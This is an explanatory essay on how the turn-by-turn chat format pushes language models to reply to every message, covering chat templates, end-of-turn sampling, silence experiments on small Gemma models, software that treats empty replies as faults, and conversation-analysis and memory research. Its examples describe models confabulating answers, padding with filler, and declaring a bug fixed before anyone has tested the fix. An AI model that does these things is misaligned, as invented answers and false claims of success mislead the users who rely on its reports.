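# How the turn-by-turn chat format forces models to produce output

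## How does a chat system get a reply to every message?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a language model, which is a program that produces text, and software that passes text between the model and a person. Nearly all such assistants work turn by turn, where a turn is one message from either the person or the assistant. The person sends a message, the software runs the model, and whatever text the model produces appears on the screen as the assistant's message. The software then waits for the person's next message.

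The software in this loop never checks whether the model can add anything useful. Every message gets a reply, including a question the model cannot answer, a "thanks", and a request that leaves out many details. Whether the loop causes invented answers, padding and premature assurances depends first on how the model produces a reply.

### From messages to one string of text

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers first train a "base model" on a huge body of writing, and it continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. A base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy,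 because lists of questions are a common kind of text. To get answers, developers train the model further on example conversations, a step called instruction tuning.

The model still receives only a string of tokens, so developers use a chat template to show who said what. The template is a fixed text layout that wraps each message in special tokens marking the speaker and the end of the message. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models built on the same base model. Their templates differ, and either model would perform far worse with the wrong markers.

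The guide also illustrates this with a short exchange. A user writes "Hi there!", the assistant answers "Nice to meet you!", and the user writes "Can I ask a question?" The software joins these messages into one string, with a marker before and after each. The opening marker shows whether the turn is the user's or the assistant's, and the closing marker is the same for both.

If the string stops there, at the end of a user's message, nothing indicates who speaks next. The model will still produce text, and Hugging Face warns that it may continue the user's message instead of replying, for example by adding "It's about my tax return." Developers can turn on a setting named add_generation_prompt, which makes the software append the few tokens that open an assistant turn. The most likely continuation is then something an assistant would write, such as "Of course! What would you like to know?"

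Not every template has a separate opening marker for the assistant. In some, the mark that closes the user's message does the same job.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, ran the trick in the other direction. They gave Llama-3-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, nothing except the marker that opens a user turn. The model wrote a user's question and stopped. Xu and colleagues then supplied the assistant's marker, and the same model answered its own question. By repeating this they collected 4 million questions with replies, good enough that a base model trained on a selection of them came close to Meta's official chat version on some tasks. It is tempting to picture the model as someone who has heard a question and owes an answer, and this result fits that picture badly. The model will write either side of the conversation, and the last marker in the string largely settles which.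 (Largely, because in longer conversations the smaller model sometimes slipped out of the user's role.)

### How a reply stops

Every assistant message in the training examples ends with a marker called the end-of-turn token, so the model learns to give that token a high probability where a reply looks complete. When the model produces it, the software stops generating text. A reply can also stop because it reaches a length limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, lists a different code for each case so that a program can tell a finished message from a truncated one.

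Chat software usually picks each token by sampling, which means drawing it at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often. (The alternative, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token.) The end-of-turn token is drawn the same way, so a reply can continue even when stopping is the most likely outcome. *The Silence of the LLaMbs* (2026), a blog post on experiments with Google's small Gemma models, traces a reply to the prompt "End this conversation immediately". After the words "Okay, fine." the model gave the end-of-turn token a probability of 61.3%, but the software drew a line break instead. The probability of stopping then fell to roughly zero, and the model went on to offer further help. In a second case, the end-of-turn token had a 77.3% chance but wasn't drawn, and the reply ran on for another 29 tokens.

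The short reply and the long one may both have been plausible texts, with the long one sampled by chance. This is a simpler reading than the post's, which describes the model as having wanted to stop. On either reading, some surplus text in chat replies comes from random sampling rather than design.

The model can produce the end-of-turn token first, which leaves the reply empty. This is very rare by default (in the Gemma tests, its probability was well under one in a billion). The format therefore requires the model to take a turn, but not to write anything in it. The pressure to write something must come from elsewhere, and there are three possible sources.

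### Where the pressure to reply comes from

A chat system's software is the most visible reason it replies to every message. The model does not run between messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that a developer's program normally sends the entire conversation so far with each request and gets back one assistant message. The model therefore cannot skip a message and reply an hour later unless the program calls it again. Some templates also require user and assistant messages to alternate strictly, and the sample template in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stops with an error if they don't.

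Software also tends to treat an empty reply as a fault. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes returns one, typically after receiving the output of a tool such as a calculator, when the model treats its turn as complete. Its advice on preventing empty responses includes, as a last resort, sending a new user message that reads "Please continue". GitLab's *Handle Anthropic invalid_request_error in Duo Chat*, a bug report about the coding company's assistant, quotes an error under which Anthropic's system rejected any conversation containing an empty message, except for a final assistant message. Under that rule, a program could receive an empty reply but could not leave it in the history once the user wrote again.

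These rules have a sensible origin, because a developer who asks for the sum of two numbers and gets a blank reply has a real problem. The software also allows for some exceptions. If Claude reaches a limit on repeated web searches in the middle of a turn, the program can send the unfinished turn back and let the model continue. Developers built that exception for work in progress, not for a model with nothing to say.

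Training is a second possible reason that a chat system replies to every message. Sebastian Raschka's *why prompt templates matter* points out that a training example already contains the assistant's response, whereas in use the text ends after the user's message. Developers also commonly measure the model's errors only on the assistant's words. The model therefore gets a lot of practice at writing replies but none at judging whether a reply is needed, unless some of the examples lack one.

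Few seem to. The post on Gemma "guarantees" that no training example anywhere had a non-response, which its author could not have known, but published data-cleaning recipes point the same way:

- *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a filter that removes empty outputs from the fine-tuning data, along with replies that break off midway.
- *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) sets out a simple rule-based filter that discards conversations with too few assistant turns or too little assistant text.
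- *Amulet* (2025), which tests how well models judge conversations, drops records with two human turns in a row as ill-formed.

Amulet's rule applied to test data, not training data, but it is the most relevant of these filters because a silent assistant would leave two human turns in a row. None of the filters targets deliberate silence, and most of the empty outputs they catch are probably errors. Even so, a model trained on filtered data never sees deliberate silence either. Training data can still include written refusals, which the Olmo team deliberately generated for part of its tool-use data.

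The third candidate is that users and graders expect a reply. After instruction tuning, developers often train a reward model, a program that scores replies, on records of which of two replies a judge preferred. If the two replies have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the standard formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the probability that a judge prefers reply 1 as 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Developers fit the scores to the recorded choices and then train the chat model to write replies that score well. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of zero has no special meaning and doesn't represent silence. Unless someone includes an empty reply in the comparisons, no judge's preference directly determines its score.

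The instructions given to language models that grade replies tend to be written as if there will always be an answer. *Olmo 3* uses a grading prompt that tells the model to score "the answer provided by an AI assistant" from 1 to 10, comparing it with a reference answer and considering its helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and level of detail. A blank reply would do badly on nearly all of these criteria. "I don't know" might do well, but only when the reference answer is also an admission of ignorance.

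The three candidates influence one another. A team may filter out empty replies because users would take a blank message for a crash, and the software may flag them for the same reason. The candidates are still worth separating because a developer can change one without changing the others. Voice systems partly illustrate this. In *People Making Conversation* (2026), only the full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time, regularly stayed silent, while hosted voice services almost always responded.

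### What goes wrong, and what a model could do instead

Confabulation, which many papers call hallucination, is invented content presented as fact. For example, if a user asks who ran the bakery on Mill Lane in 1911, a model whose training covered nothing on the matter might reply, "Emil Hartwig, who took it over from his father." The term comes from the study of human memory, where, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), it refers to false narratives that fill gaps in knowledge and come with high confidence. The same paper distinguishes confabulation from semantic illusion, in which the knowledge is present but unused. People who know that Noah built the ark will still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard. Having to reply is a plausible cause of errors when the knowledge is missing, but it explains much less about the Moses error,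 where a correct reply was available.

People also confabulate when asked questions they cannot answer. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a method for collecting examples of this. One person, asked about a type of American retirement account, made up a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts at 65, using proper financial vocabulary.

Filler is text that occupies a turn without adding information the user needs. For example, a user writes "Great, that worked", and the model replies, "Wonderful! Getting these settings right can make a real difference, and I'm here if anything else comes up." *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) studies a related category, boilerplate, which it defines as replies that are interchangeable within their class, such as stock refusals and stock responses to thanks. The two categories overlap only partly, because a stock refusal does tell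 the user that the model won't help, and filler can be written for a specific conversation.

False closure means presenting a question or task as settled when it is not. For example, a user reports that a program crashes every night, and the model suggests updating a library and ends with "That resolves the issue." The advice may be good and its facts correct, but the last sentence is unjustified because nobody has run the program since.

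A model can do things other than answer a question. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chat assistant when a parcel will arrive, and the assistant has no delivery data. It could abstain by saying it doesn't know. It could ask for the order number. It could defer by promising to check when the courier publishes its times at six. It could return an empty reply, so the customer sees nothing. Or it could end the conversation, so the customer can't send it any more messages.

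A model can abstain or ask a question in ordinary text, which any chat system can deliver. It can also promise to follow up at six, but if the software calls the model only when the customer writes, it won't be able to keep that promise, which will have falsely suggested that the matter was taken care of. An empty reply requires no new ability from the model, but the application must accept a blank message.

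Ending a conversation takes a dedicated tool or token, which assistants have mostly lacked. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play the user and gave it a token for ending the chat. They placed the token after the assistant's last message in each conversation, because people mostly leave without announcing it. They also cite earlier work in which ordinary assistant models, told to play users, usually kept talking instead of ending the chat. Since a user is free to leave at any time, this hints that training is a cause of the behavior.

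It is only a hint, and it is still unclear how much each source of pressure contributes. If the software causes most of the invention, filler and false closure, giving the same model an honest alternative to answering should sharply reduce them. If training and grading are the main cause, models will keep guessing even where "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

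## Can a chat model say nothing when asked to?

In a short online video, a creator known as Husk asks ChatGPT to let him have the last word. Ossama, a blogger who transcribed the exchange, says the model is OpenAI's GPT-5.2. ChatGPT promises to do so, but when Husk says "Bye", it replies "Bye". He tells it that not letting him have the last word would mean it hates him, and then that speaking again would mean it wants him to die. Each time, it replies with another promise ("So, I'll just stay completely silent now"). When Husk says he is heading out, ChatGPT replies that it is staying quiet. He says "So, you're gone", and it replies that it is still there for just a second.

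The GPT-5.2 label is probably wrong. Husk's videos test ChatGPT's voice mode, and Willison (2026) points out that until July 2026 voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, whose knowledge stopped in 2024. The behavior is better supported than the label, because Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026) describes the failures in his videos as real, and other people have run into the same failure. Disotto, in *ChatGPT saying goodbye to ChatGPT is the funniest thing I’ve seen*, describes a clip of two phones running ChatGPT, neither of which can leave a goodbye unanswered. Each phone receives the other's goodbye as a new message and replies to it, so the exchange continues.

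To keep its promise, ChatGPT would have had to give Husk's next message an empty reply. Ossama at first blamed a conflict in training, in which raters' rewards for being helpful had outweighed their rewards for following instructions and avoiding harm. An engineer who studies model internals then suggested a simpler explanation: the training data contains no empty replies, so the model gives an immediate end-of-turn token almost no probability. Ossama tested this in January 2026 and published the results as *The Silence of the LLaMbs*.

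### Tests on two small models

The tests used Gemma-2-2b-it and Gemma-3-1b-it, two open models from Google with roughly 2 billion and 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Ossama wrote 60 prompts. Twenty were ordinary, such as "What is the capital of France?", and twenty asked for silence, such as "Say nothing". The other twenty were edge cases, including an empty message and "This is a test. Do not respond."

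For 54 of the 60 prompts, the probability of stopping immediately was displayed as 0.0%. The underlying probabilities were above zero, at about 1.4 in 10 billion for Gemma 2 and 2.4 in 10 billion for Gemma 3. A true zero would have meant that something in the software forbade an empty reply.

Ossama then added 50 to the end-of-turn token's score, and the model stopped without writing a word. A language model gives each possible token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the token's probability is e^*z*ᵢ divided by the sum of e^*z* over all tokens. Adding 50 to one score therefore multiplies that token's odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. Odds of one in 10 billion become roughly 500 billion to one in favor, and adding only 23 would have made them about even. The test could have failed only if the score had been minus infinity, which is how software bans a token outright, so the result shows only that the token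 wasn't banned. The newsletter announcing the results, Ossama's *Silence of the LLaMbs*, lists boosting the token among the things that "didn't work", which contradicts the post.

The prompt "Your response should be empty" raised the probability of an immediate stop to 0.58%, and "Generate no tokens" raised it to 0.23%, tens of millions of times the usual level. Ossama then wrote ten prompts aimed at getting an empty reply. The most effective, "Your output must be empty and contain no characters whatsoever", raised the probability to 3.34% on Gemma 2, but the model still produced a line break. On Gemma 3, the probability stayed at 0.0% for all ten prompts.

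The wording that worked best sounds like a specification for a computer program, where empty output is an ordinary result. In conversation, people often say "okay" first when told to "say nothing", and the models may have learned that from their training text. There are too few prompts to be sure, and "Tell me about yourself, but stay silent", at 0.18%, doesn't fit the pattern.

The reply that ran on past "Okay, fine." came from Gemma 3, and the other prompts help explain why one unlucky draw mattered so much. Across all of them, Ossama found that the probability of stopping stays flat and then spikes, so if sampling misses one spike, the model writes at least one more sentence. Greedy decoding would have ended that reply at "Okay, fine.", but the model would still have replied. Sampling can explain why a farewell runs on, but not why the model wrote one after being told not to.

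In the last experiment, Ossama fine-tuned Gemma 3 on requests for silence, each paired with an empty reply. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. After five examples, the probability of an immediate stop on silence prompts was 85.96%, and after ten it was 99.71%. A version trained on nine examples gave empty replies to all 20 requests for silence and 18 of the 20 edge cases, and it still answered all 20 ordinary prompts.

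### What the Gemma results support

So the architecture permits silence, but Google's training had made it extremely unlikely. Ossama also concludes that the models had never seen an empty reply. That would explain the results, but so would training that actively discouraged silence because raters or reward models consistently scored some words above none. A handful of examples might reverse that training just as quickly, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

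Chat models may struggle to say nothing because they saw few empty replies in training. Other developers' data-cleaning recipes make this explanation plausible but don't establish it for Gemma. The filters in *Olmo 3* removed at most 1% of the data from most sources in each phase, so empty replies must have been scarce in those sources even before filtering. The rule-based filter in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* measures the share of assistant turns that are short, as part of a procedure meant to favor "non-trivial" behavior.

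The model may also have been tested on prompts it was trained on, since Ossama reports no separation between the two sets. But the nine training examples can account for at most nine of the 38 empty replies. At least 29 were replies to prompts the model hadn't trained on, so it did more than memorize its training prompts. It may not have generalized far, since "Say nothing" and "Don't respond" are nearly the same prompt.

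A harder test would use messages that mention silence without asking for it. Ossama pointed out before running the experiments that "Don't respond to trolls" is advice about trolls, so a model should not go silent in response. None of the prompts quoted in the results tests this. The ordinary prompts ask about quantum entanglement or the sum of two and two, and are easy to tell apart from a request for silence. Nobody has checked whether a fine-tuned Gemma responds to someone who asks how to stay silent in a police interview, and it might well return a blank.

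### Larger models

Ossama's broadest claim is that prompting will never reliably produce silence in a model that hasn't been trained to stay silent, so fine-tuning is the only way. The models in these tests are tiny by current standards, and the limited evidence on larger models makes the claim doubtful.

Anthropic's documentation describes Claude's occasional empty replies as two or three tokens long with no content. One cause it gives is the layout of the conversation. If a developer's program adds user text after every tool result, Claude follows the pattern and ends its turn. This happens without further fine-tuning, so the preceding text alone can make an immediate stop likely. The same sensitivity could make silence less likely in a conversation like Husk's, where every earlier message had received an answer.

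The preprint *Cross-Model Semantic Void Convergence Under Embodiment Prompting* reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly returned empty output when told to embody "null" concepts, but answered control prompts normally. The models returned empty output for a wider range of prompts when told that silence was allowed.

However, blank output from a large model is easy to misread. Many current models write hidden reasoning before their visible answer, and if they reach the length limit while still reasoning, the user gets nothing. In related tests posted on the forum Hacker News, rayanpal_ capped Gemini 3 Flash at two output tokens, and it returned nothing for every prompt, including "Hello", probably because of the cap. The preprint reports that its own findings don't depend on the token limit. If that holds up, the two models were ending their turns immediately. Even then, telling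 a model to be nothing is an indirect way to ask for silence, and it is quite different from wanting the last word in a conversation.

The support forum post *Unable to Validate Empty Responses* describes a voice assistant built with tools from a company called Vapi. Its instructions tell it to return an empty string unless an automated system asks for information or it is leaving a voicemail. The assistant seems to have obeyed, since the customer who wrote the post complains that Vapi's testing tool rejected the correct empty response. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, did worse on a similar instruction. In *Ask chat completion to respond an empty string*, a developer describes telling it to output nothing if no headline in a list matched a topic, but it kept writing a sentence to say that none did. These are two anecdotes about different models, so they can't establish a trend, but they suggest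 that ordinary instructions are sometimes enough to get an empty response.

Without an instruction, a large model may write at length in reply to almost nothing. Austin's Nerdy Things (2026) sent Claude Opus 5 a message consisting of two hash signs and got back 1,849 tokens on average. Three hyphens drew 1,326 tokens, but three asterisks drew only 254. Two hash signs open a heading in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The blog argues that the model responds to this syntax rather than to the emptiness of the message. It apparently treats the marks as the start of a document and continues it.

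### What software does with an empty reply

Even when a model is right to stay silent, the software around it usually treats an empty reply as a fault. *Gemini API Empty Response Bug Report* records a user of Google's Gemini models reporting blank replies, and a staff member answering that "it should always be a correct response or an error". The user had been extracting company listings from 50 scanned files of German directories from the 1930s, and five of the files repeatedly produced empty replies with no error message. The user later suspected that the model had used its whole allowance of 65,536 tokens on hidden reasoning. The staff member's rule is obviously right for this user, but it doesn't allow for a blank reply that the model was supposed to return.

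Silence is even more of a problem in phone systems. In *LLM turn silently lost mid-call, no retry*, a customer of a voice-agent platform describes a call that went dead for a minute while the caller asked "are you still there?" The platform's staff had acknowledged that a turn that succeeds but contains nothing to speak "currently has no safety net".

Other developers' tools treat an empty response as a failure. Vercel's toolkit for AI applications has a specific error for it, *AI_NoContentGeneratedError*, which the documentation attributes to the model's provider. In December 2025 hannesrudolph (2025) changed Roo Code, a programming assistant, so that it quietly tries again when a model returns neither text nor a tool call, and shows an error only after two or more failures in a row. Retrying makes sense if the empty response was a glitch, but if it was deliberate, a retry gives the model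 another chance to say something unnecessary. If a model would correctly stay silent half the time in some situation, and each attempt is independent, it would stay silent through two attempts only a quarter of the time, and the user would then see an error message.

Kimi K2.5, an open model, was ending its turns with no text after it finished using tools. Tunguz (2026) changed his program to fill the empty turn with the assistant's most recent message and present that as the final answer. This will often be what the user wanted, but if that message was "I'll check the figures now", the user gets that sentence as the result of the check.

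Tools for testing models are also built on the assumption that a model will always produce output, which matters because developers tend to improve what their tests can measure. The Vapi customer tried two ways of checking for silence, an exact match with an empty string and a judgment by another model. Neither check ran, because the tool raised an error when there was no output. Vapi's support staff said that a fix was unlikely soon, since the error exists to catch invalid responses. Mindgard's help page *Empty Output* warns that blank replies may cause its security-testing product to misclassify the system under test.

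Researchers can also be unsure what a blank means. *VisionTrap* (2025), a test built on unanswerable questions about images, found that GPT-4o produced no output for 39 questions when it was given answer options, and calls these "silent failures". Silence is arguably a better response to an unanswerable question than a made-up answer, but a blank doesn't show whether the model stopped at once or the request failed. On *DNR-BENCH*, a spoof benchmark with the single prompt "Do not respond to this message" and a brick at the top of its leaderboard, a perfect score can't be distinguished from a crashed server.

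A testing tool could use Anthropic's stop codes, and the error code that a failed request returns, to tell whether the model chose to stop, was cut off, or crashed. Someone would still need to decide whether stopping was right, because Claude's empty replies after a tool result carry the same code as a silence the user asked for.

Most developers who want silence have the model write a placeholder instead. The GPT-3.5 user told the model to write "EMPTY" when it had nothing to report, and it did so at once. Vapi's staff suggested having the assistant output a "silent" tag and removing it before the text reaches the speech system, so that the caller hears nothing and the logs show that the silence was intended. Researchers train special silence tokens for group conversations on a similar principle. Placeholders work because the model writes a short, ordinary reply, which its training has made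 easy, and the software receives text, which it can handle.

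## How do people use silence and endings in conversation?

Chat software treats a missing reply as a sign of trouble, and so do people who ask a question aloud and hear nothing back. In the 1960s a few American sociologists began recording ordinary talk and transcribing it down to the length of the pauses. Their approach, conversation analysis, describes in detail when people are obliged to reply to each other and how they end that obligation.

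### Who speaks next

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, wanted to explain how people mostly manage to speak one at a time, although nobody has fixed the order of speakers or the length of their turns. In their account, a speaker builds a turn out of units, such as a sentence, a clause or a single word, and listeners can usually tell in advance where a unit will end. A speaker is entitled to one unit. When it ends, these rules apply in order:

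1. If the speaker has picked someone to go next, for example by asking them a question, that person has both the right and the duty to speak.
2. If not, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the speaker may go on, but doesn't have to.

If the speaker goes on, the same rules apply at the end of each new unit until someone else takes over.

If the speaker hasn't picked who talks next, anyone present may speak, and sometimes nobody does. Sacks and colleagues call this silence a lapse. In one of their transcripts, a person praises a companion's sweater, the companion answers "mm huh", and neither speaks for the next 90 seconds. If the companion had been asked a question, the same silence would have been a delay, because an answer would still have been due.

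Chat software makes the assistant reply to every message, as if each were a question addressed to it, and removes the option of staying silent. Sacks and colleagues contrast conversation with debates and interviews, where the order of speakers is fixed in advance. A chat with an assistant is closer to an interview in this respect. When two people talk, the listener can pass up an optional chance to speak, knowing that another will come. A chatbot that passed one up would have to wait for the user to write again, which might never happen.

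### Why silence after a question means something

Schegloff and Sacks, in *Opening up Closings* (1973), call a question and its answer an adjacency pair. An adjacency pair is two consecutive utterances by different speakers, in which the first calls for a particular kind of second. For example, a greeting calls for another greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal.

Schegloff's *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (1968) calls the link between the two parts conditional relevance. Once someone produces the first part, people expect the second. If it comes, they hear it as a response to the first. If it doesn't, they notice that it is missing, and Schegloff calls it "officially absent" to distinguish it from everything else left unsaid at that moment.

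Schegloff worked this out from roughly 500 phone calls to and from the police. In all but one, the person who picked up the phone spoke first. In the exception, the police called the American Red Cross, somebody lifted the receiver and said nothing for a second, and the caller said "Hello." Schegloff's explanation was that a ringing phone is a summons, which makes an answer due. When no answer came, the caller summoned again. (People do give up eventually, and Schegloff's impression was that they repeat a summons three to five times at most.)

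People also draw conclusions when an expected response doesn't come. If nobody picks up the phone, the caller concludes that nobody is home. If the other person is clearly in the room and awake, they can still refuse to answer, but their silence looks like sulking or an insult.

A silence can change what the other person asks for. Schegloff and Sacks quote a story about a man visiting San Francisco whose hosts were paying for his room. He asked them on the phone to book one for his parents too. He heard "a deep silence" at the other end, took it as reluctance, and added that his parents would pay for their own.

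So people feel pressure to reply too, and the chat format did not invent it. Language models learn from text that such people wrote, and may pick up some of the habit before any chat training. (Not reliably, given that a base model may continue a question with more questions.)

A question puts pressure on people to respond, but they can respond without knowing the answer. In one of Schegloff's examples, someone who is asked "Have you seen Jim yet?" first asks whether Jim is in town, learns that he got in yesterday, and only then says no. The delayed "no" still counts as an answer. Someone who can't attend to a summons immediately can say "Just a minute", and someone who doesn't know the answer to a question can say so. The pressure to respond, called conditional relevance, may explain why a model responds to a question, but it doesn't explain why the model writes something false.

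### What people can do besides answer

People usually respond very fast. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, used recordings from ten languages to measure how long people took to respond to a question. The recordings were on video and the questions were of the yes-or-no kind, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, which puts the overall mean at 208 milliseconds. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, list the mean for each language:

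| Language | Mean gap (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 7 |
| Tzeltal | 67 |
| Yélî Dnye | 71 |
| Dutch | 108 |
| Korean | 182 |
| English | 236 |
| Italian | 309 |
| Lao | 419 |
| ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom | 423 |
| Danish | 468 |

Stivers and colleagues report that speakers of all ten languages they studied tended to avoid talking over each other and to keep silences short. These silences are shorter than the time needed to find and prepare a single word, which is upwards of 600 milliseconds according to Levinson's *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* (2023). Listeners must therefore start preparing a reply while the other person is still talking.

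The pattern may be looser in some places. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of conversation in the Australian language Garrwa, cites an average of 750 milliseconds between question and answer, measured over 62 cases. About half of the silences in the same recordings lasted more than 900 milliseconds. The methods differ from those of the ten-language study, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Garrwa speakers seem comfortable with silences that would feel long to many others.

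People can respond without speaking. In the ten-language study, people who nodded or shook their heads responded faster than people who only spoke. People also confirmed faster than they disconfirmed, so even a short delay can be a sign that the answer will be no. A whole turn can be just "mm". Students interviewed for *When Politics Gets Personal* described getting out of political arguments with a shrug or a roll of the eyes, and one could tell from a man's look that it was "time to drop it". People can also let a topic lapse and return to it later, or walk away.

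A text chatbot has few of these means. It can write "mm", but that arrives as a full message like any other. It can't nod, it usually can't leave, and its delays reflect how long the model takes to run, so a user learns nothing from them about the answer. (Voice assistants can make more use of timing, although some treat every sound as a turn.)

### How people end a conversation

The rules of turn-taking include no way to end a conversation. Whenever one person finishes, someone may speak next, so the turns could go on forever. Schegloff and Sacks asked how two people reach a point together where one finishes, the other says nothing, and neither hears this as a silence. Going quiet doesn't work, because the other person may take it for anger or brusqueness.

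People usually end a conversation with a pair of farewells, such as "bye" and "bye". Both are needed because the second speaker, by replying, shows that they have understood the attempt to end the conversation and agree to it. After that, neither is expected to say more.

People can't say goodbye at just any point, since the other person may have something left to say. They lead up to it with a pre-closing, such as "OK" or "We-ell", said by itself at the end of a topic. The speaker passes on raising a new topic, which gives the other person a chance to raise one. If the other person also passes, they can say goodbye. If not, the conversation picks up again. In one call, a woman says "Okay, thank you", hears "Okay dear", and starts again with "OH BY THE WAY" to praise a station's new programming. Talk can continue long after a pre-closing. In one 85-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing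 comes on page 20.

Paired farewells also help explain the goodbye failures in ChatGPT's voice mode. When Husk said "Bye", ChatGPT replied. In any other conversation that would have been polite, since people expect a "bye" in return, but it was wrong here because Husk had asked for the last word. The two phones that kept answering each other's goodbyes are a clearer failure, because between people no reply is due after the second goodbye.

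People who share a living room, an office or a car can fall silent and start talking again without greetings or goodbyes. Schegloff and Sacks call this a "continuing state of incipient talk". A chat window that stays open on someone's screen all day is arguably more like this than like a phone call. If so, many of the assistant's polite endings are unnecessary.

### Conversations rarely end when people want

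Even with these conventions, people seldom stop at the moment they would like. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and colleagues tested this in two studies that appeared in 2021, which Mastroianni retells in Experimental History's *Do conversations end when people want them to?*

In the first study, 806 people answered an online survey about their most recent conversation. Only 17% said it had ended when they first felt ready, while 48% said it had gone on too long and 34% had never felt ready for it to end. On average, the conversations were seven minutes longer or shorter than people wanted.

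The survey covered only one side of each conversation, and outside events may have cut some conversations short. For the second study, the researchers therefore brought 366 people into a laboratory in pairs to talk about anything, for as long as they liked between 1 and 45 minutes. Everyone had to stay for the full hour, so nobody could leave early by ending the conversation sooner. Of the 183 pairs, 57 were still talking at 45 minutes. The researchers excluded these pairs because they had not chosen when to stop, but including them gave the same results.

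Among the remaining 252 people, 16% said the conversation had ended when they wanted it to, 52% had wanted it to end sooner and 31% had wanted it to continue. Only 30% of the conversations ended when at least one person wanted. The Harvard Gazette reports that about 2% ended when both people wanted, which is two or three of the 126 pairs.

One reason is that the two people wanted the conversation to end at different times, 10 minutes apart on average, so no single ending could have suited both. They also misjudged each other's preference by an average of 9 minutes.

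Many news reports summarized this as "conversations go on too long". Experimental History rightly disputes that summary, since nearly a third of the people wanted more. The Conversation (2021) called the 2% figure "in a sense, cause for celebration", because in the other 98% people were cooperating until they could part politely. That reading is generous, since the studies asked people what they had wanted and didn't measure cooperation. People also answered afterwards, so some may have misremembered what they wanted. They still rated their enjoyment of the laboratory conversations at 5.41 out of 7.

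Most of the difficulty of ending a conversation disappears with a chatbot, because the user can close the window at any moment without having to judge when another person would like to stop. A long farewell therefore serves little purpose, although some companion apps discourage users from leaving.

### "Thanks, that's all"

Suppose someone who has been getting help with a spreadsheet formula writes "thanks, that's all". "Thanks" commonly pairs with "you're welcome", so a short reply is due. "That's all" works as a pre-closing, in which the user shows they have nothing to add and offers the other side a free turn.

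A colleague at the next desk could say "sure", nod, or go back to work and let the conversation lapse. The colleague could also add, "Oh, by the way, that formula breaks if there are blank cells." If the thought came ten minutes later, the colleague could mention it then.

A chatbot normally has to reply when a user says thanks. "You're welcome" completes the exchange and takes a second to read. A warning about blank cells would also be a good use of the turn, and the chatbot has more reason than the colleague to give it immediately, because it may not get another chance.

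When a user has just offered to end the conversation, a closing line such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?" is harder to defend, because the user must then either answer it or leave it unanswered. Asking a question is a way of choosing who speaks next, and Sacks and colleagues observe that conversations rarely end right after one. The chat format requires the model to reply, but a two-word reply would be enough, so the format can't fully explain the extra question.

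If the chatbot instead returned an empty reply, the user would have trouble interpreting it. People read meaning into a silence once they know that the other person is there and has heard them. Colleagues in the same office can see each other, so a silence after "thanks" is easy to understand. On the phone, someone who hears nothing can say "Hello?", partly to check that the line still works. A chat user can't tell whether the message was received, because an empty reply looks the same as a crashed server or a lost connection.

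An app could offer an equivalent of a nod by putting a small tick beside the user's message to show that the assistant had received it and had nothing to add. This would work only if the model reliably used the tick instead of writing another paragraph.

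## Does being made to answer cause invention?

People who don't know an answer can normally say so, but psychologists have run experiments that don't let them. Software developers do much the same to a language model when they have it fill in a form instead of writing a message. In both settings, researchers can ask the same questions with and without the option to say "I don't know", and see how much of the invention comes from requiring an answer.

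### When people can't say "I don't know"

In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) gave 71 students at the University of Haifa a quiz of 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. The students first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They then took the same quiz again, but could leave questions blank. Some of them won one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, while the others lost ten for each wrong answer.

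About half of the students had to come up with answers instead of picking from a list. In the first round, 47% of their answers were right. In the second, they could leave questions blank, and 76% of the answers they gave were right, or 88% when a mistake cost ten shekels. With the smaller penalty, that is roughly 28 right and 32 wrong answers in the first round, and 23 right, 7 wrong and 30 blank in the second.

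The students hadn't remembered anything new in between, since only about 1% of their answers changed. In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a person finds the best candidate answer, estimates the probability that it is right, and gives it if the estimate reaches a threshold. Higher penalties raise the threshold, and requiring an answer to every question sets it to zero. On this account, the students already had the wrong answers in mind, and the requirement only stopped them from withholding them.

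People can withhold wrong answers only if they have some sense of which ones are wrong. Koriat and Goldsmith tested this with 30 more students and a set of deceptive questions, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. Permission to leave blanks raised accuracy from 28% to 75% on ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on deceptive ones. The deceptive questions were also harder, but that doesn't explain the gap, because accuracy on a mix of ordinary and very hard questions still rose from 11% to 63%. If models work similarly, permission to abstain will do little to improve the accuracy of a model that can't distinguish its guesses from its knowledge.

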